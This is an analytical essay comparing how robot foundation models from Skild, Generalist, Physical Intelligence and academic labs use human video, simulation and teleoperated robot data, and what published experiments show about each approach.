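Several of Skild's competitors have moved towards human data faster than Levine has. Generalist AI trained GEN-1, released in April 2026, on more than half a million hours of "physical interaction data", and says the model does not require large teleoperation or simulation datasets. Its predecessor used 270,000 hours five months earlier. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that GEN-1's pre-training drew on human activity recorded with wearable devices. The article *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*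 describes these as "data hands", pincers that people wear while doing manual work. This would count as handheld-gripper data in Skild's table, where the company rates it only moderate for scalability. That rating now looks too low, since half a million hours is about 57 years of continuous recording.

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* also suggests that broad pre-training doesn't remove the need for data close to the task. More pre-training helped even when the model had only 5.6 hours of data for a task, but the best models, with success rates of up to 99%, had more than 550 hours.

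Dyna Robotics (2026) used data further removed from the robot. It pre-trained its DYNA-2 model, announced in August, on over a million hours of egocentric video, which it equates to about 170 years of waking life. Tesla is also turning to recordings of its workers, according to its executives. An hour of video does not have the same value as an hour of data from a sensor-equipped pincer, which records movement directly, so these totals can't be used to rank the companies.

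Physical Intelligence has started to use human video too. According to Live in the Future, π0.7 trained on data from many robots, videos of people and robots' own attempts, and matched the company's specialist models at making coffee, folding laundry and assembling boxes. Now that both sides use human recordings, their clearest remaining disagreement is over simulation. Skild relies on it to make its model robust, Generalist says it can manage without much simulation, and Levine would add it once the model has a foundation of real experience.

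Skild and Physical Intelligence also differ in what they ask of customers. Skild wants S1 to learn a new task from a single video. Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside developers in October 2026 (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Developers upload data, fine-tune a model on it and run the result on their own robots.

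## What experiments show about replacing robot data

Skild's evidence that one video can teach a robot a new task comes from a controlled study it published with S1 in August 2026. The study helps answer how much data a robot needs, but it is much less useful on the other point in dispute, whether human video and simulation can replace robot data when a robot has to handle objects. Other laboratories have produced better evidence on that.

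### What one video was worth to S1

Skild AI trained two models with the same data, the same amount of computing and, apart from the part that takes in the prompt, the same design. One model received each task as a video of somebody doing it, and the other received a written instruction, as a conventional VLA does. Skild repeated this with datasets ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 hours, and tested the models on tasks that appeared in the data and on tasks that didn't.

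With 1,000 hours of data, the written instruction worked better on the seen tasks, by 53% to 43%. According to Skild, a video contains so much detail that a model with few examples focuses on the wrong parts of it. As the data grew, the video-prompted model overtook the language-prompted one on these tasks. The gap was far wider on unseen tasks, where the video-prompted model scored 66% and the language-prompted one 9% at 100,000 hours. This makes sense for a movement the model has never made, since the words "flip the pancake" don't convey how to do it. Pathak told Wessling that after a robot flipped a pancake, his team searched all of Skild's data for any example of flipping and found none.

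Skild also tested how many demonstrations the language-prompted model would need to catch up, by post-training it on up to 2,000 teleoperated demonstrations of unseen tasks. It estimated that about 380 were as useful as the single video. NVIDIA says that collecting 380 could take a person 50 to 100 hours, or 8 to 16 minutes each. For a plant-potting task, Skild's team recorded the video in six minutes, and the robot started work five minutes later. But with 2,000 demonstrations, the language-prompted model reached 86% and outperformed the video-prompted model.

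S1 still worked when Skild moved the objects up to 30 centimetres from their positions in the video or swapped them for similar ones. It did much worse when the new layout forced it to use the opposite arm. S1 seems to take more than just the goal from the video, which is a weakness if the person in the video has a different body from the robot's.

All of these percentages are success rates for single steps, averaged across tasks. When the robot failed a step, a person corrected the failure so that Skild could grade the next step. S1's long tasks can have dozens of steps. If a task had 20 steps and the robot had an independent 66% chance of completing each, it would complete the whole task unaided about 0.02% of the time (0.66 to the power of 20). Even at 86% a step, it would finish about 5% of the time.

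This estimate is rough because S1 often tries again after a failure. If it had two more tries at every failed step, each with the same chance of success as the first, it would finish about 45% of the time. Skild didn't say whether a step completed on the second try counts as a success. If it does, the 66% already includes the benefit of retrying. Failures may also be concentrated in a few hard tasks, in which case S1 would finish the others more often. Skild has published videos of S1 working through ten-minute tasks, but its post gives no rate for completing them without help.

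A bigger limitation for the argument about data is that Skild compared two kinds of prompt rather than two kinds of training data. One video replaced several hundred teleoperated demonstrations of the new task, which is a real saving and supports Pathak's argument. But both models had already trained on the same mix of data, so nobody can tell from the scores how much of S1's skill came from video or simulation and how much from teleoperation. NVIDIA's September 2026 account of S1 still lists teleoperation among the sources, without giving proportions. To find out whether S1 could do without teleoperation, Skild would have to retrain it without that data.

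### Human video after robot data

Physical Intelligence tested human video more directly, with Levine among the researchers. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues started from π0.5, a VLA the company had pre-trained on robot data. They gave people head and wrist cameras and recorded three to five hours of each of four household tasks. Software tracked the hands in three dimensions and converted their motion into a path for the gripper. It did not estimate how far the hand was open, so the model had to learn from robot data alone when to close the gripper.

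They then fine-tuned the model on an even mix of this human data and robot data from the most similar task. Each test depended on something that only the human data contained. For example, the robot put eggs into cartons in its data, while the people sorted eggs by colour in theirs.

| Task | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
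| Clearing a table of new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models pre-trained on less varied robot data, or on none. Adding human data didn't help the models with no robot data in pre-training, or those with a quarter of the full variety of scenes and tasks. At half the variety, it still didn't help on the dresser task and may have made performance worse. Clear gains appeared at three quarters of the variety, and they grew when the pre-training also included other types of robot.

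This favours Levine's order, with robot experience first, but it also partly supports Pathak. On the egg and dresser tasks, human data was nearly as good as a similar amount of data from the robot itself. On clearing the table it was much worse, with 25% for human data alone against 65% for robot data. Data from a different model of robot arm also helped on that task, but less than data from the robot's own arm. These results fit Skild's idea that a person is another kind of robot fairly well, since human data, like data from a different robot, was useful but second best.

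But Kareer and colleagues used human data only for fine-tuning, with just a few hours per task. They showed that a little human video is useless to a model without a foundation of robot data. Pathak's plan depends on whether a large amount of human video could serve as that foundation, which they did not test.

### Human video before robot data

In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) pre-trained one model on 5,000 hours of egocentric human video and an identical one on 5,000 hours of data from many kinds of robot. Both started from Wan 2.2, a video generator, and learned to predict both the next images and the next movements. For the human video, software estimated the hand's path and when it gripped. The researchers then trained both models on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations, 100 for each of 15 tasks.

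The researchers scored each model by how far its predicted movements were from those in held-out robot recordings. Lower scores are better. The unseen tasks are 25 tasks that the demonstrations didn't cover. The bottom row is calculated from the percentage improvements the researchers report.

| Pre-training | Error on seen tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
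| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |
| Neither | about 0.010 | about 0.027 |

Human video and robot data worked about equally well on seen tasks. On unseen tasks, the error was about 20% lower with human video than with robot data, and it kept falling as the amount of video increased from 100 to 5,000 hours. Adding more robot data had no consistent effect on unseen tasks.

This is the best controlled evidence for Pathak's order, though it is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports success rates on real robots that are 52.5% and 90% higher, but those figures compare pre-training on human video with no such pre-training. The model pre-trained on human video succeeded 92.5% of the time with familiar objects and 90% with new ones, against 40% and zero for the model without it. Ma and colleagues did not test the model pre-trained on robot data on a real robot,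 so its disadvantage was measured only in prediction error, and a policy that predicts recorded movements slightly better can still fail at the task.

The 100-hour datasets also differed in their number of examples. The human video held about 45,000 trajectories and the robot data about 8,000, because teleoperated arms move slowly and spend a lot of time idle. This is an advantage of human video for a developer who pays by the hour, but it also means that one human trajectory may be worth no more than one robot trajectory.

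The robot data may have been poor. On unseen tasks, pre-training on 5,000 hours of it was barely better than no pre-training, which is hard to reconcile with the gains that Kareer and colleagues got from robot pre-training. Ma and colleagues blame the fixed workstations and scripted tasks in the laboratories where most of the data was collected. Physical Intelligence had collected its data in many homes. Both experiments suggest that variety matters, but neither compared human video with equally varied robot data. *EgoStudy* (2026) held the robot data fixed, changed only the human video, and also found that more diverse video transferred better to robots, as did complete episodes and detailed captions.

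Generalist AI's account of GEN-1 provides stronger evidence from working robots. GEN-1 was pre-trained without any robot data. After about an hour of robot data per task, it averaged 99% on folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuums. That counts against Levine's order. But Generalist's wearable pincers are much like a robot's gripper, so the embodiment gap was far smaller than it would be with ordinary video. The result therefore supports Pathak's claim that pre-training doesn't need teleoperation more strongly than it supports pre-training on YouTube videos.

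### From a video to a simulator to a robot

*X-SIM* (Dan, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of Pathak's original plan, because it combined human video with simulation, which none of the experiments above tested, and used no teleoperation at any stage. The researchers used a camera that also records depth to film a person moving an object, then scanned the object and the room to build a realistic copy in a simulator. Software tracked the object through the video and ignored the hand. In the simulator, a virtual arm practised by reinforcement learning and earned more reward the closer it brought the object to each position in the video. The arm could grip the object in any way.

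That first policy was given the exact position of everything, which a real robot doesn't have. The researchers therefore replayed its successful attempts with different lighting, camera angles and starting positions, and trained a second policy to choose movements from the images alone. They then ran this policy on a real arm. In an optional last step, they had the robot make ten attempts, replayed them in the simulator, and trained the policy to treat each real image and the matching simulated image as the same scene. This raised progress on the tasks by 8% on average, even though some of the ten attempts had failed.

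The method did better than copying the person's hand, especially where the arm couldn't move the way the person had. In a test of placing a mustard bottle, it succeeded 90% of the time after one minute of human video, compared with 70% for a policy trained on ten minutes of teleoperation.

This favours Pathak and partly answers Goldberg's doubts about simulated contact, since one of the five tasks was a precise insertion. The margin over teleoperation is less impressive given how the comparison was run. The researchers ran ten trials of each method, so 90% against 70% is nine successes against seven. At their rate of one demonstration a minute, the teleoperated policy learned from only ten demonstrations. The one minute of video also excludes the time spent scanning the room and training in simulation.

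The objects were all rigid, too. Dan and colleagues left the simulator's friction and mass at their default values, which worked for a bottle, a shoe and a mug. Cloth would be much harder, and their method can't yet handle it because it requires objects that keep their shape. They also needed a scan of every scene, which ordinary internet video doesn't include. X-SIM shows that a robot can learn to handle some objects without teleoperation, but it learns one task at a time, and Pathak wants one model for all tasks.

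### Hours used and trillions claimed

Skild's largest S1 dataset contains 100,000 hours, or about 12 million half-minute episodes. Skild AI had called for trillions of examples, and even one trillion is more than 80,000 times as many.

The gap is smaller if each example is a single moment instead of a whole attempt. At 50 moments a second, 100,000 hours contain 18 billion examples, and a trillion would take about 5.6 million hours, which could be close to Pathak's "millions of hours." But Skild counted trajectories in its footnote, which are whole attempts. By that measure, the company got its best published results with a tiny fraction of the data it had said was necessary.

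S1's step score of 66% is too low for most jobs, so it doesn't prove that 100,000 hours is enough. GEN-1 is better evidence against needing trillions of trajectories. It was trained on half a million hours of data, equal to about 60 million half-minute episodes, and with an hour of robot data per task it reached 99% success on several simple tasks. Generalist says other tasks have not reached that level. None of these experiments gives a reason to pick trillions as the number, though a robot that can do anything in any home may need that many trajectories.

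Ma and colleagues found diminishing returns from more human video, with error falling by roughly the same amount each time the data grew tenfold. Going from 100 hours to 5,000 cut error on unseen tasks by 0.003, and if the trend continued, another cut of that size would take 250,000 hours, or fifty times as much data. The collection they drew on could supply that, with more than 800,000 hours of egocentric video, while they put all public robot data at about 20,000 hours. This supports Pathak's case for video without relying on figures in the trillions.

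### How much data a new task needs

Skild's figure of 380 demonstrations depends heavily on the task and the model. In Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published the same month as the S1 study, GEN-1.5 averaged 59% on ten short tasks after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. With about 50 demonstrations, or five minutes of data, it reached 83%. Its tasks, such as opening a jar or a zip, are about as long as one step of Skild's, so the scores are more comparable than they look. But Generalist's demonstrations usually included the recorded movements of a handheld gripper, whereas S1 had to infer the movements from video. S1 also had to keep track of a task for up to ten minutes, while GEN-1.5's memory holds only 30 seconds.

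When Skild AI introduced S1, it argued that pre-training may stop mattering once there are enough demonstrations of one task, because policies trained from scratch can then match the best performance of a post-trained foundation model. It cited *FACTR 2* (Oh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which Pathak co-wrote, but the paper's experiments support only part of the claim. The researchers trained policies on 250 demonstrations for each of five fiddly tasks, including fitting belts around pulleys and screwing on caps, and the robots completed about 82% of the stages on average. But they compared these policies only with one another, not with a pre-trained robot model. The policies also weren't trained entirely from scratch, because the part that processes images had been pre-trained on ordinary pictures.

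Generalist did make the comparison, with much less data per task, and got the opposite result. Its robots averaged 19% without pre-training and 64% with the pre-training of its earlier model, GEN-0. GEN-1's 99% is harder to compare because it also reflects other improvements. Both findings can be true, since pre-training should matter most when demonstrations are scarce. Real robot data suits a factory that does one job all year, where collecting a few hundred demonstrations may be the simplest solution. But collecting demonstrations for every job is a poor way to prepare a robot for a thousand different ones, which is the case Pathak cares about.

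Oh and colleagues also found that a robot can learn much more from the demonstrations it already has. They trained a small network to predict how much torque the motors need when the arm moves through empty air. Any extra torque must come from touching something, so an inexpensive arm can sense contact without a force sensor. They fed this signal to the policy and sampled the second before each contact, when the gripper has to line up with its target, five times as often during training. On the belt task, these two changes raised the score from 15% to 77% with the same 250 demonstrations. The signal comes from the current in the robot's motors, so videos of people can't provide it.
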